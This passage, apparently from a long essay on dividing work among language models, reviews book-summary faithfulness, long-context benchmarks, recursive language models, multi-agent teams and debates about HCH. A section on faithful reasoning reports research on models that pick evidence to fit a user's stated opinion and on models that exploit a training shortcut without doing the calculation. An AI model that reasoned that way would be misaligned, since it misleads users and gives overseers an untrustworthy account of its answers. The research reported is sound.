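The average book had about 121,000 tokens, so Claude 3 Opus, which did best, usually read the whole text at once. GPT-4 was as faithful with tiny chunks as GPT-4 Turbo was with chunks nearly fifty times as large. Because these are all different models, the study can't separate the effect of splitting the book from the quality of the model.

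Each summary contains more than 20 claims, so few summaries are entirely faithful even when a high share of the claims are. The readers accepted every claim in only five of the 130 summaries. They also said that 52% of Claude 3 Opus's summaries and 85% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's left out important things. At least a fifth of Claude 3 Opus's summaries gave too much weight to the end of the book, whereas the GPT-3 model of 2021 tended to focus on the beginning.

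Kim and colleagues also tested whether models could do the checking, using seven of the books. They scored how well each model identified unfaithful claims, with 1 as a perfect score. GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.26 when it saw only the passages the readers had quoted, and 0.39 when it saw the whole book. Claude 3 Opus scored 0.58 with the whole book, still too low to replace the readers.

The low score with quotations fits what happened to Ought's judges, who also saw only a few selected lines. One reader had trouble choosing evidence for claims about style and intent, and said that "an accurate citation would be the whole book". About half of the unfaithful claims that Kim and colleagues analysed took indirect reasoning to refute, so no single line contradicted them.

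### Book summaries in 2025 and 2026

GPT-3 could read about five pages at once, but some later models can read a million tokens, enough for almost any novel, so most single books no longer need to be split. Researchers still use both methods for books that exceed a model's limit, as in *BookAsSumQA* (2025).

Even models that read a whole book can leave out most of its details when they summarise it. In *Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs*, Deng, Lee and colleagues (2025) gave models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet entire novels, most of them too recent to have been in the training data. Each question was about one short section of a novel, and the model answered with a summary. Depending on the model and the type of question, the answers included 76–95% of the section's central themes, 43–64% of the supporting points and 11–38%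 of the fine details. The answers were most likely to miss details from the middle of a book.

A summary is supposed to leave out most details, so some of this loss is harmless. But these models omitted facts relevant to the answer even though they had the question and the whole text. Summarising itself may therefore cause some of the problems that Wu and colleagues attribute to splitting.

Such tests are still hard to interpret when the books are famous, because models can summarise them from memory. Fu, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models and Book Summarization*, had GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 summarise 25 classics, sometimes from the full text and sometimes from memory. The same two models then judged which summaries were more complete. On average, summaries written from the text did better. For *The Count of Monte Cristo*, however, summaries written from memory won almost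 every comparison for some pairings of summarising and judging model. The judges didn't check the summaries against the book, so invented events could have made a summary seem more complete.

*Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization* (2025) tries to repair the tree of summaries by passing selected passages of the original text upward, either alongside the summaries or in place of them. A worker near the top could then correct a summary that misstated the original. Clara's tin box would probably still be left out, because passages chosen to match a summary wouldn't include something the summary had omitted.

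In the most recent measurements, *LongNovel* (2026) gave models a text of up to about 100,000 tokens and a summary, and asked whether the summary contained false statements. Half of the summaries did, many because the researchers had planted errors. On the longest texts, DeepSeek V4 Flash was right 83% of the time, GPT-5.2 74% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 67%, where guessing would give 50%. With only 100 summaries at that length, each figure could be off by eight or nine percentage points. The test doesn't measure how often these models make mistakes in their own summaries.

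*LongNovel* also tried checking summaries piece by piece. A program cut each summary into short pieces, found the part of the novel that matched each piece, and rejected the summary if any piece failed the check. GPT-5.2 did about as well this way as when it read everything, scoring 75% on the longest texts. The older DeepSeek-V3 fell from 67% to 50%, which is no better than guessing.

This method combines the verdicts using the weakest-link rule that Ought used, which judges a summary by its worst verdict, so an unreliable checker can reject many sound summaries. Splitting the task helped the weaker model in Elicit's experiment, but there every check came with the relevant source text. Here, a search program first had to find the right part of the novel.

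## Language models that split long texts, compared with models that read them whole

Current models can read all of Clara's novel at once. *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) gives GPT-5's limit as 272,000 tokens, enough for a little over two novels of that length. Gemini 3.1 Pro, from February 2026, has a limit of a million. Splitting may still help, because models get less accurate as a text gets longer, even when it is well within their limit.

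### How accuracy falls with length

*One Thousand and One Pairs* (2024) introduced NoCha ("a novel challenge"), a test of whether models understand whole novels. Readers of fiction published in 2023 and 2024 wrote 1,001 pairs of claims about it, each pairing a true claim with a nearly identical false one. For Clara's novel, a pair might be "Clara keeps the house because of something her brother buried" and "Clara keeps the house because of something Edmund buried". The model gets the entire book and one claim at a time, and scores a point only if it judges both claims in a pair correctly. Random guessing would score 25% on average, and a model that called every claim true would score zero.

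When NoCha came out, GPT-4o did best, with 55.8% of pairs correct. Models did much better on claims that a single sentence could settle than on those that required the whole book. These scores are more than two years old, and newer models may have been trained on discussions of the books. NoCha's results also don't separate the effect of length from the difficulty of the claims, because every model reads every book in full.

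The benchmark *Oolong* (2025) does vary the length. The model must judge nearly every line of a text and then combine the judgments. For example, it might get a list of thousands of short questions and have to report how many of them ask about a place. Each judgment is easy, and no search will find the answer, because the text doesn't state it anywhere. A second part of the benchmark uses transcripts of real conversations. Scores are out of 100, and the column headings give the length of the text in tokens:

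| Model | Lists, 8,000 | Lists, 32,000 | Lists, 128,000 | Conversations, 55,000 | Conversations, 175,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 90.9 | 81.9 | 62.4 | 64.7 | 54.1 |
| GPT-5 | 85.6 | 76.1 | 46.4 | 58.7 | 36.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.1 | 56.8 | 25.1 | 60.0 | 47.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74.4 | 55.7 | 48.0 | 50.6 | 26.7 |

All four models can read at least 200,000 tokens at once, so every text fitted. But on texts of 128,000 tokens, about the length of a novel, GPT-5 scored barely half what it scored on 20-page texts. An obvious remedy is to give it 20 pages at a time and add up the results.

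But Gemini 3 Pro more than doubled its predecessor's score on the longest lists. Newer models have replaced all four, and they may lose less accuracy as texts get longer. Any advantage that splitting had in 2025 could therefore be smaller now, at least for texts that fit in a model's context window.

The decline also depends on the task. According to Zhang and colleagues, leading models can reliably find one planted sentence in more than a million tokens of unrelated text but struggle with Oolong at far shorter lengths.

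### A model that reads through code

In the recursive language model of Zhang and colleagues, a program stores the text as a variable (a named item in the memory of a Python session) instead of passing it directly to the top-level model. The program gives the model only the text's length, its beginning and instructions for accessing it. The model then writes code, the program runs it, and the model sees the first part of whatever the code prints. The model can keep writing code until it stores an answer in a variable called Final.

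One command sends a piece of text and a question to another model, which reads the piece and answers. Because this command works inside a loop, a few lines of code can ask the same question about thirty chunks or three thousand. The answers go into new variables, which the top model can search, cut up or send to other models without reading them itself.

The variable serves the same purpose as Ought's pointers, and the top model has the role of the top worker. Unlike the summarising tree, this system can go back to the text. To answer why Clara won't sell, the top model might search the novel for "sell", print the lines around each match, and find the buyer's plan to dig a pond. It could then use a helper to check each of the thirty chunks for events in the garden, and one of these checks would turn up the tin box, but the system would miss the box without a question about the garden.

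In the 2026 revision of their paper, Zhang and colleagues tested the method on four main tasks. CodeQA has multiple-choice questions about collections of program files, the largest with 4.2 million tokens. BrowseComp-Plus has questions whose answers come from several documents in a set of 1,000, which totals 6 to 11 million tokens. The other two are Oolong, with 50 tasks of 131,000 tokens each, and Oolong-Pairs, with 20 tasks of only 32,000 tokens each, in which the model must list every pair of entries that meets some condition.

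GPT-5 was the top model and the cheaper GPT-5-mini did the helpers' work. At depth 1, helpers simply read and answer. At greater depths, they can run their own code and call helpers of their own. The table gives scores out of 100, with the average cost per question where the paper reports it:

| Method | CodeQA | BrowseComp-Plus | Oolong | Oolong-Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 reads directly | 24.0 ($0.13) | 0.0 | 44.0 ($0.14) | 0.1 ($0.16) |
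| Summarises earlier text when full | 58.0 ($1.31) | 70.5 ($0.57) | 46.0 ($0.13) | 0.1 ($0.13) |
| OpenCode, text in a file | 64.0 | 94.0 | 52.0 | 4.8 |
| Recursive, no helpers | 58.0 ($0.18) | 88.0 ($0.44) | 36.0 ($0.37) | 43.9 ($0.69) |
| Recursive, depth 1 | 62.0 ($0.11) | 91.3 ($0.99) | 56.0 ($0.43) | 58.0 ($0.33) |
| Recursive, depth 3 | 58.0 ($0.15) | 92.0 ($0.51) | 58.0 ($0.51) | 76.0 ($0.39) |

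Only the two Oolong tasks compare the methods on texts that GPT-5 could read whole. On Oolong itself, depth 1 beat direct reading by 12 points, which could be luck with 50 tasks. On Oolong-Pairs, the difference between 0.1 and 58 is far too large to be luck. The most dramatic gain, on BrowseComp-Plus, doesn't show that splitting is better than reading the whole text, because the text was too long for GPT-5. Some CodeQA texts were also too long for it.

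OpenCode is an ordinary coding agent, a model that works by running commands on a computer. With the text in a file, it did about as well as the recursive model on every task except Oolong-Pairs. Claude Code, another coding agent, similarly scored 84.0 on BrowseComp-Plus but 6.5 on Oolong-Pairs. So most of the benefit on the first three tasks seems to come from keeping the text outside the model and searching it. Helpers matter when nearly every line needs a judgment that code can't make. Without them, the top model had to guess from keywords, for example by assuming that a question containing "where" asks about a place.

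Oolong-Pairs is easier than the plan of showing every pair of chunks to a worker, though the two sound similar. Once helpers have labelled each entry, code can compare the labels of all the pairs with very little computation, so nobody has to read two entries together. This wouldn't work for Clara's tin box, because no helper would think to label it as relevant to the sale of a house.

### Where direct reading wins

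Zhang and colleagues also gave GPT-5 texts of about 8,000 to 1,000,000 tokens. The recursive version did consistently better than GPT-5 reading the whole text only when the text was longer than about 16,000 tokens, or 40 pages of a novel.

Splitting can also lower scores on longer texts. With no helpers, the recursive version of GPT-5 scored 36 on Oolong, compared with 44 for direct reading. Qwen3-Coder, an open model, scored 36 when reading directly and 48 at depth 1, but only 26 at depth 2 and 32 at depth 3. It often made mistakes in its code, and at greater depths its helpers wrote faulty code too. On CodeQA, Qwen3-Coder did best with no helpers.

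A typical recursive run costs less than having the model read everything, but the average is higher because a few runs continue for a long time without finding an answer. Qwen3-Coder made thousands of calls for simple tasks until the researchers added a warning to its instructions. The system is also slow because the researchers' version makes the calls one after another.

A further test used difficult problems built from smaller ones that depend on each other. Here the text was short and the reasoning long. GPT-5.2 solved 38.7% on its own and 50.6% as a recursive model. However, the average hides large differences between subjects:

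| Subject | GPT-5.2 alone | Recursive | Recursive, with hints on how to split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 36.6 | 93.0 | 99.0 |
| Logic | 53.6 | 86.7 | 99.0 |
| Chemistry | 37.0 | 50.0 | 52.0 |
| Computer science | 40.4 | 11.0 | 46.0 |
| Mathematics | 26.0 | 5.6 | 32.0 |

In mathematics and computer science, the model lost most of its ability when it had to work out how to divide the problem, and regained it when someone told it how. The helpers were the same in both cases, so they could evidently do the pieces. Turkomatic's workers had the same trouble planning in 2012.

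Models can learn some of the skill of splitting long texts. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small model, on about 1,000 recursive runs by Qwen3-Coder. This training raised its score by a median of 28% across the four main tasks. The training tasks came from outside these four, so the model must have learned habits that carry over, such as looking at a sample of the text before splitting it. GPT-5 also split Oolong tasks better after seeing worked examples, even examples of unrelated tasks.

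### Three sources of error

Splitting a long text helps when it causes less error than reading the text whole. *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) divides the error into three parts. *Task noise* arises when understanding one chunk depends on information in another. *Model noise* is the error that grows with the length of the text a model reads. *Aggregator noise* comes from combining the reports on the chunks badly.

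Suppose each worker wrote the best report its instructions allow and an ideal manager combined them. The share of a perfect score that they would reach is the task fidelity. The aggregator fidelity is the share of that result the real manager achieves with the same perfect reports, and the model fidelity is the share that remains when the real workers write the reports. The system's overall fidelity is the product of the three:

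ρ(system) = ρ(task) × ρ(aggregator) × ρ(model).

If the split and the manager each kept 90% of a perfect score and the workers kept 80% (invented values), the system would keep about 65%. Better workers could raise that to 81% at most. Any further gain would require changing the manager or the split.

Xu and colleagues then prove that splitting beats direct reading on a long enough text, assuming that the loss from direct reading grows faster than in proportion to the length and that splitting loses at most a fixed amount per chunk. Loss here is the negative logarithm of fidelity, so that losses add up. For example, if a text has T chunks, direct reading might lose T²/1000 and splitting T/50. At 10 chunks, direct reading would then achieve 90% of a perfect score and splitting 82%. They would be equal at 20 chunks, and at 40 chunks direct reading would achieve 20% and splitting 45%.

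Splitting can win and still do poorly. In this example, it keeps less than 2% at 200 chunks. The second assumption also excludes the hardest questions about novels, where one missing link can ruin the answer even if workers handle each chunk well.

The experiments used texts of 128,000 tokens, split into chunks of 1,000 to 64,000 tokens, and models from 2024 such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1. The models could look up a value in a list of labelled entries about equally well with any chunk size. Splitting improved results on summaries, questions about documents, and tasks such as finding the second-smallest number in a long list. It made results worse when the models had to identify characters from dialogue, because the clues were spread across the text. On some tasks, a weaker model reading chunks did better than GPT-4o reading the whole text.

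The number task shows how a reasonable-sounding instruction can fail. If one chunk contains 3, 5 and 9 and another contains 4, 8 and 11, the second-smallest number overall is 4. But if each worker reports only the second-smallest number in its own chunk, the manager receives 5 and 8 and can't recover the answer. Each worker must instead report its two smallest numbers. In the experiments, a planning model rewrote the instructions this way, which noticeably improved the results. Xu and colleagues treat this as a reduction in aggregator noise, but the bad instruction arguably belongs under task noise, since even a perfect manager couldn't find 4 from 5 and 8.

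They couldn't measure the three kinds of noise directly, so they inferred them from how scores changed with chunk size and instructions. The best chunk size for questions about documents was between 8,000 and 32,000 tokens, depending on the model, and five trial documents were enough to find it or come close. Overlapping neighbouring chunks by 1,000 tokens made little difference on average, perhaps because cases like Edmund's birthplace, where an overlap would help, are rare.

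Applied to the questions about Clara, the model gives different advice for each kind:

- *Where was Edmund born?* All three kinds of noise are low. A current model can simply read the book, and splitting gains nothing.
- How many letters does Clara's brother send? Counting is what models do badly on Oolong, so model noise is high and splitting should help. The duplicate letters are a source of task noise, but a manageable one.
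- For the reason Clara won't sell, task noise dominates if the workers report only once. A second round of questions reduces it. For a single novel, direct reading is probably the better choice, because the model then has both passages in front of it, though it may still fail to connect them.
- Whether Edmund is generous also suffers mainly from task noise, as long as nobody suspects him. Once somebody does, helpers can list every gift and every request for money with its date, and code can compare the dates. The question has then become a count.

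The last case helps explain why results on long texts can look encouraging. Most tests specify what the model should count or which claim it should check. A reader without those instructions has to notice the pattern unprompted, which is harder when the text is split.

### Splits that someone else supplied

Models can be extremely reliable when the task has already been split for them. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks this takes at least 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. In earlier experiments, leading models usually succeeded with up to five or six disks but failed almost completely with more.

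Meyerson and colleagues used a separate call to GPT-4.1 mini, a small and cheap model, for each move. Each call received the strategy, the positions of the disks and the previous move, then returned the next move and the new positions for the next call to use. The system sampled answers for each step until one was three votes ahead of every other. It discarded any answer that was badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, because such answers were more often wrong.

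If each call is right with probability *p*, the voting stops at a lead of *k*, and only one wrong answer competes with the right one, the chance of getting all *s* steps right is

[1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ]⁻ˢ.

If one call in 1,000 is wrong, a lead of two votes would give about a 35% chance of completing the million steps, and a lead of three would give 99.9%. The lead needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so much longer tasks need few extra votes. The system made no errors in the actual run.

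The researchers tested whether mistakes were independent, as the calculation requires. In two runs over the same 10,000 steps, no step went wrong both times. But during the full task, some steps had more repeated mistakes than chance would explain, and one needed 18 rounds of voting. Discarding suspicious answers helped mainly by reducing these repeated mistakes, since it had only a small effect on the average error rate.

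This is impressive evidence about carrying out instructions, which is all Meyerson and colleagues say they meant to test. They decided in advance what a step was and put the strategy in every prompt. A short computer program can also solve the puzzle. Elkins's lambda calculus experiment was similar, since he knew the method before he began.

The puzzle also has two features that a novel lacks. The positions of 20 disks fit into 20 digits, and those digits contain everything a later worker needs from the previous half-million moves. No one has such a summary of the first 150 pages of Clara's novel. The votes are also easy to count, because two correct moves are identical. For answers in prose, Meyerson and colleagues suggest having a model decide which ones mean the same thing, but the vote would then depend on that model's judgment.

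Yang and colleagues, who proved the recursion theorem described earlier, also trained models to use their "call" and "return" commands. One task was satisfiability, which means deciding whether some choice of true and false values makes every clause of a logical formula true. The model picks a variable, calls itself with that variable set to one value, and tries the other value if the first fails. A trained model with three billion parameters got 98% of easy puzzles right, 95% of medium ones and 64% of hard ones, though it had never trained on hard ones. GPT-4o scored 70%, 55% and 49% on the same three levels, and guessing gives 50%. But GPT-4o was not trained on this method, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of recursion from that of training.

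The second experiment is fairer because all the models were the same size and learned from the same examples. Each model had to decide who wins from a position in Go on a 4 × 4 board and write out the search that proves it. On positions like those in training, the recursive model reproduced the correct search 91.8% of the time, compared with 73.4% for a model that wrote everything in one growing text. When the search was longer than any in training, the figures fell to 38.5% and 1.0%. A third model, which could erase old work and keep a summary, scored 5.6% on these longer searches.

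*Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap in arithmetic. The problems look like add(square(double(2)), 1), and only the last digit of each result is kept. Doubling 2 gives 4, squaring 4 gives 16, which is kept as 6, and adding 1 gives 7. The recursive model sees square(4) by itself and returns 6, while the comparison model sees the whole calculation so far. Both were nearly perfect on calculations up to the length used in training. On calculations 25% to 50% longer, the recursive model was right 99.3% of the time and the comparison model 24.5%. At more than five times the training length, the recursive model scored 76.4% and the comparison model 9.7%, about the 10% expected from guessing a digit.

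The recursive model handles longer calculations almost as well as shorter ones because they consist mostly of small steps it has already seen. It got worse only where the individual subtasks also became longer than those in training. In all these experiments, a program written by people produced the training examples, so the models learned to follow a given way of splitting problems, not to devise their own.

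### Isolated subquestions and honest reasoning

Splitting may also make it harder for a model to give reasons that have little to do with how it reached its answer. Suppose a user asks, "I think Edmund was generous. Was he?" A model that reasons in one continuous text has the user's opinion in front of it throughout, so it might settle on yes at the start and then choose evidence to fit. A helper that is given only the question "What did Edmund ask for in the week after he gave Clara the necklace?" hasn't been shown that opinion, so it can't shape its answer to match.

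In *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023), Ansh Radhakrishnan and colleagues compared three ways for a language model to answer general-knowledge and reasoning questions. Reasoning is *faithful* if it reflects how the model actually arrives at its answer. In the first method, called chain of thought, the model reasoned step by step before answering. In the second, it wrote subquestions and answered them all in one text. In the third, it answered the subquestions in separate calls that did not include the original question, then used those answers to answer the original question.

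To measure faithfulness, the researchers cut the reasoning short or inserted mistakes into it. If the final answer stayed the same, the model probably hadn't relied on the reasoning. They also added misleading cues, such as a suggested answer, and checked how much accuracy fell. Using separate calls gave the most faithful reasoning overall, but it was less accurate than ordinary chain of thought and kept only part of the improvement that step-by-step reasoning brings over answering at once.

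We should expect some loss of accuracy, because a subquestion like "When did he leave?" may be unclear to someone who can't see the rest. The faithfulness tests can also overrate a system that mechanically combines the replies it receives. Its answer will change whenever someone corrupts a reply, so it will look faithful even if it asked poor questions. The model in that study is also long out of date.

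The Go experiment of Yang and colleagues is a later and stricter test, because a program can verify every step of a proof. The model that wrote one long text named the right winner in 96.9% of its answers, but only 81.6% also had a valid proof, so about 15% named the right winner without one. For the recursive model, the figures were 99.2% and 96.9%, a gap of about 2 percentage points. Here, isolating the subtasks improved both accuracy and reasoning, perhaps because the rules of Go make each subtask clear without its context.

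*Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* shows one way that seeing the whole text can harm a model's reasoning. In six versions of the arithmetic task, the researchers added a shortcut that gave the right answer throughout training. In one version, the final answer always matched a number from deep inside the calculation, so a model could copy that number instead of doing the calculation. The shortcut was visible in the text of the whole calculation but not in the separate subtasks that the recursive model worked on.

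After training, the researchers broke the link between the shortcut and the answer. The accuracy of the models with the full view fell from almost perfect to between 0.3% and 14.7%. In the copying version, 92.7% of their answers were the copied number. The recursive models stayed between 86% and 99.7%. In one version, the recursive model had been less accurate than the full-view model before the link was broken (90.3% against 99.7%), so hiding the rest of the text lowered accuracy there.

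The paper explains this with a learner that picks the simplest rule consistent with its training examples. If copying the answer from the text always works and is simpler than calculating it, the learner copies and doesn't learn to calculate. The researchers prove that whenever such a learner finds a rule using the full text that is simpler than any rule using only the subtask, it will get at least one of its training subtasks wrong when given that subtask alone.

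These were very small models tested on artificial problems, and the designers knew exactly which parts of the text were irrelevant. With a novel, hiding the other 290 pages from a worker removes the user's hint about Edmund but also most of the evidence against him. The top model still has the hint in its input when it writes the subquestions. If it sends thirty workers a request for examples of Edmund's generosity, it may get a dozen accurate replies that all support the wrong conclusion.

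## Organisations and teams of AI agents at work

Companies divide up intellectual work every day, on problems far larger than any in the experiments. John Wentworth sees companies as strong evidence that people are bad at splitting such problems, and he thinks office experience should have warned everyone that Relay would fail. He presents this as a deliberately one-sided rant that reports his intuitions, and says his considered views are usually kinder. Since 2025, developers have also put teams of AI agents to work on research and programming. These teams provide some evidence about which of a company's troubles would remain if its employees were nearly identical and wanted the same thing.

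### Contracts and lasers

A business owner who needs a contract knows what she wants but not much about law, while her lawyer knows the law but not much about what she wants. If the work could be divided without loss, they could write as good a contract as a business owner who was also an expert in contract law. Wentworth expects the expert owner's contract to be better in most cases. At technology companies, he has seen a product designer who can also program do much better than a designer working with a programmer. Companies have long had good financial reasons to find a way to divide such work well, but he knows of no general solution.

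Wentworth blames a shortage of coordination and of good interfaces. An interface is an agreed description of what one piece of work must provide to another. For example, a wall socket lets someone design a kettle by knowing the voltage and the shape of the plug, but nothing about power stations. Wentworth accepts that production lines and competitive markets are good ways to split up the work of making physical goods, but he thinks many intellectual problems have no such interfaces, and that a plan for AI safety based on splitting problems could fail because of a single subproblem that nobody can split.

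Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who used to work in engineering teams, agrees that ten people can design a better device than any one of them could alone, but in his experience they have to keep explaining things to each other until they all understand much of the same material. In his last job he sketched algorithms, studied the specifications of lasers and programmable chips, and worked out what the users needed, although he wasn't the best person at any of these. He needed to know about all of them because the best way to solve a problem with a laser is sometimes to change the algorithm, and a problem with a chip may disappear once somebody notices that the users need something slightly different. He expects the project would collapse if a company replaced the ten people with a hundred who each had a tenth of the time.

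A worker with 15 minutes and a question about lasers will look for a better laser. Nobody sees both facts that matter, as with the tin box and the pond in Clara's novel. Engineering may be harder in one respect, because engineers can change any part of the design and so have many more possible connections to consider. But Byrnes is describing his own experience, and nobody measured how much overlap his teams needed.

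### Would copies have the same problems?

Wei Dai, who writes about AI safety and is sceptical of HCH, doubts that companies are good evidence against it. The economic theories that explain why firms exist, and where they waste effort, all assume that people have different interests. If everyone in these models wanted the same thing, most of the waste would disappear, and it would be hard to explain why large firms exist when people could work as independent contractors. The workers in HCH are copies of one person, so their interests should rarely conflict.

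Wentworth replied that assigning credit is hard even among people who share a goal. If a product sells badly, the cause may be the design, the price or the advertising, and even honest colleagues may be unable to tell which. He had worked at start-ups of about 20 people who mostly wanted the same thing, and they still had plenty of trouble coordinating.

An example from the same discussion supports him. Early in the Covid pandemic, a group of housemates spent hours every week negotiating what each of them was allowed to do. They then replaced the rules with a charge of $1 for each one-in-a-million chance of catching the virus. Someone who went to a dinner with a risk of 30 in a million paid the house $30 and didn't have to ask anyone. The charge helped because each person could see from a single number how bad a risk would be for everybody else. It wasn't there to stop cheating, since the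 housemates already trusted each other to report their risks honestly.

Dai accepted that working out such costs takes effort, but pointed out that HCH has unlimited free labour to do it. This is a fair answer for an imaginary tree, but it doesn't help a real group, where somebody has to pay for every extra message.

Copies would also share a single set of working rules that nobody has to teach again, an advantage Rohin Shah pointed out in the dispute over Relay. He thought a group of copies of himself would do far better than one, if they had time to get used to a shared method and adapt it. Wentworth thought a small team of copies of himself would also do better than one, but that they would refuse to form a bureaucracy.

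Larger groups get more done. One commenter had the impression that almost every start-up funded by the investor Y Combinator that was later worth at least $100 million had more than 100 employees. Wentworth answered that success leads to hiring, and that Instagram had about 13 employees when Facebook bought it for $1 billion. Another commenter guessed, from a handful of mostly programming projects, that output grows with the square root of the number of people. A team of 100 would then produce ten times as much as one person, or a tenth as much per head.

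None of this settles the question Wentworth cares about, which is whether a group can succeed when every member does only a small, simple part. A company's employees may stay for years and learn a great deal about the whole business, so their output is weak evidence of what workers who leave after 15 minutes can achieve.

### A research team of near-copies

Members of an AI team are often copies of one model, or of two closely related models, and they have no careers to protect. If conflicting interests caused most of the trouble in companies, these teams should coordinate well.

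Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a team in which a lead agent plans the research and usually starts three to five other agents at once. Each searches the web with its own context and reports what it finds. The lead agent can then start more agents or write the answer. On Anthropic's internal test, a team with Claude Opus 4 as the lead and Claude Sonnet 4 as the helpers scored 90.2% higher than Opus 4 alone.

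One task was to name all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The team split up the work and found the answers, while the single agent searched slowly and failed. This task is unusually easy to split, because knowing who sits on one company's board hardly helps in finding another's.

In Anthropic's data, a single agent uses about 4 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat and a team about 15 times as many, so a team uses nearly four times as many as a single agent. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online, the number of tokens used accounted for 80% of the variation in performance. Anthropic says that teams work mainly because they help use enough tokens on a problem. Much of the 90.2% may therefore come from the extra tokens, and Anthropic's account includes no result for a single agent with the same number of tokens.

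Early versions of the system coordinated badly. Lead agents sometimes started 50 helpers for a simple question, and helpers distracted each other with too many updates. When a lead agent simply told its helpers to research the semiconductor shortage, one investigated the 2021 car chip shortage, while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. These agents had no rival interests, so their failures support Wentworth's view that a shared goal isn't enough.

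The remedy fits Shah's argument, however. Anthropic's engineers rewrote the lead agent's instructions so that it gave every helper an objective, a format for its report, advice on tools and sources, and clear limits to its task. They also told it to use one agent making 3 to 10 searches or other tool calls for a simple fact, and more than ten agents for complex research. Every later lead agent could follow these rules without further training.

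The lead agent still couldn't redirect its helpers while they were searching, and the helpers couldn't coordinate with each other. Anthropic therefore considered teams a poor choice when all the agents need the same context or depend heavily on one another's work. It also said that most programming offered less work that agents could do in parallel. A laser problem that calls for a new algorithm would suit a team poorly for the same reason.

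### Teams and single agents with similar budgets

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the effect of teamwork from that of extra computation. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on six kinds of task. Single agents and teams had the same tools, instructions and total limit on reasoning rounds. In one type of team, a lead agent directed the others. In another, the agents worked separately and a final step joined their results without comparing them.

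| Task | Single agent's success rate | Change with a lead agent | Change with separate agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +81% | +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | 0% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −1% | −11% |
| Repairing software | 52.2% | −3% | −15% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | −19% | +2% |
| Crafting in Minecraft | 56.8% | −50% | −70% |

(The changes are relative, so +81% means a rise from 34.9% to 63.1%.)

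Two other types of team let the agents talk to each other. These did better on some tasks, gaining up to 9% on web research, but even the best of them lost 39% on crafting. The average change over all the tasks and types of team was −0.3%, but this average includes a very large gain on one task and a very large loss on another.

The crafting task shows how a team can create unnecessary work. To make a diorite wall in the game Minecraft, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved six blocks of diorite into place and crafted the wall in three turns. A team assigned the recipe to one agent, a check of the available materials to a second and the crafting to a third. The recipe took only a moment to look up and every agent could already see the materials, so only the third agent did useful work. In the financial task, by contrast, three agents could separately study news about regulation, company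 filings and business operations, and the lead agent could combine their findings.

Kim and colleagues also fitted a formula to all 260 combinations of model, task and type of team. It suggests that adding agents tends to hurt performance once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. For combinations left out of the fitting, the formula correctly predicted the best arrangement 87% of the time. But those combinations came from the same six kinds of task, so this is weak evidence that the formula would work for a new kind. Someone with a new task would still have to judge whether it can be split up well.

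Each model attempted only 20 software repairs, so the 3% loss on that task amounts to two or three runs out of 160. Kim and colleagues also report that teams used 1.6 to 6.2 times as many tokens as a single agent for the same performance, so the budgets weren't equal in every sense. Their finding that separate agents amplify errors 17.2 times is an estimate of the extra work that coordination failures cause. The share of tasks that failed rose by a factor of only about 1.1 to 1.3.

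A stricter comparison comes from Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, who fixed the number of tokens that each system could spend on thinking. They also gave a simple argument for expecting a single agent to win. Let C be everything the single agent can see, M the messages that the members of a team write from it, and Y the correct answer. Then

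I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M),

where I measures how much knowing one thing tells you about the other. Messages written from a text can't contain more information about the answer than the text does. Anyone who has the text could also write the same messages and answer from those, so the best possible use of the text is at least as good as the best possible use of the messages.

This argument applies to an ideal reader. A real model may overlook something in a long or confusing text, and a good set of messages might then preserve more than the model takes in. Splitting a long novel among thirty workers could therefore still help, but the inequality implies that any benefit must come from the weaknesses of the single reader or from extra computation.

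The experiments used questions that need several facts in order. A made-up example is "Which country's king opened the bridge next to this poet's birthplace?" Tran and Kiela tested four models and five types of team. With 500 tokens of thinking, single agents were right 39.0% of the time on average, teams that debated 38.0%, and teams that worked through the question one step at a time 37.6%. At every budget above 100 tokens, the single agent was either the best system or statistically tied with it. At 100 tokens, debating teams were right 37.0% of the time and single agents 29.0%, though Tran and Kiela say that the models do no useful reasoning with so few tokens.

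They also found that earlier comparisons could have favoured teams. Gemini 2.5 tended to stop well before using up a large thinking budget in a single call, while several calls with the same total budget produced more visible thinking. A team could therefore do more work than a single agent given the same budget.

These questions suit a single agent particularly well, because they are short and each step needs the answer to the one before. The S&P 500 task has neither feature. The two studies suggest that a shared goal and near-identical members don't make a team efficient when the task has few independent parts.

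### Half a million lines in eleven days

The most impressive divided project so far is in programming, though a year earlier Anthropic had thought most programming a poor fit for teams of agents. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Jarred Sumner moved Bun, a set of tools for running and building JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig to Rust. The Zig version had 535,496 lines. Sumner estimated that the move would have taken a small team of engineers a full year, and he did it in 11 days in May 2026. He works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and he used an unreleased version of Claude Fable 5 for much of the work.

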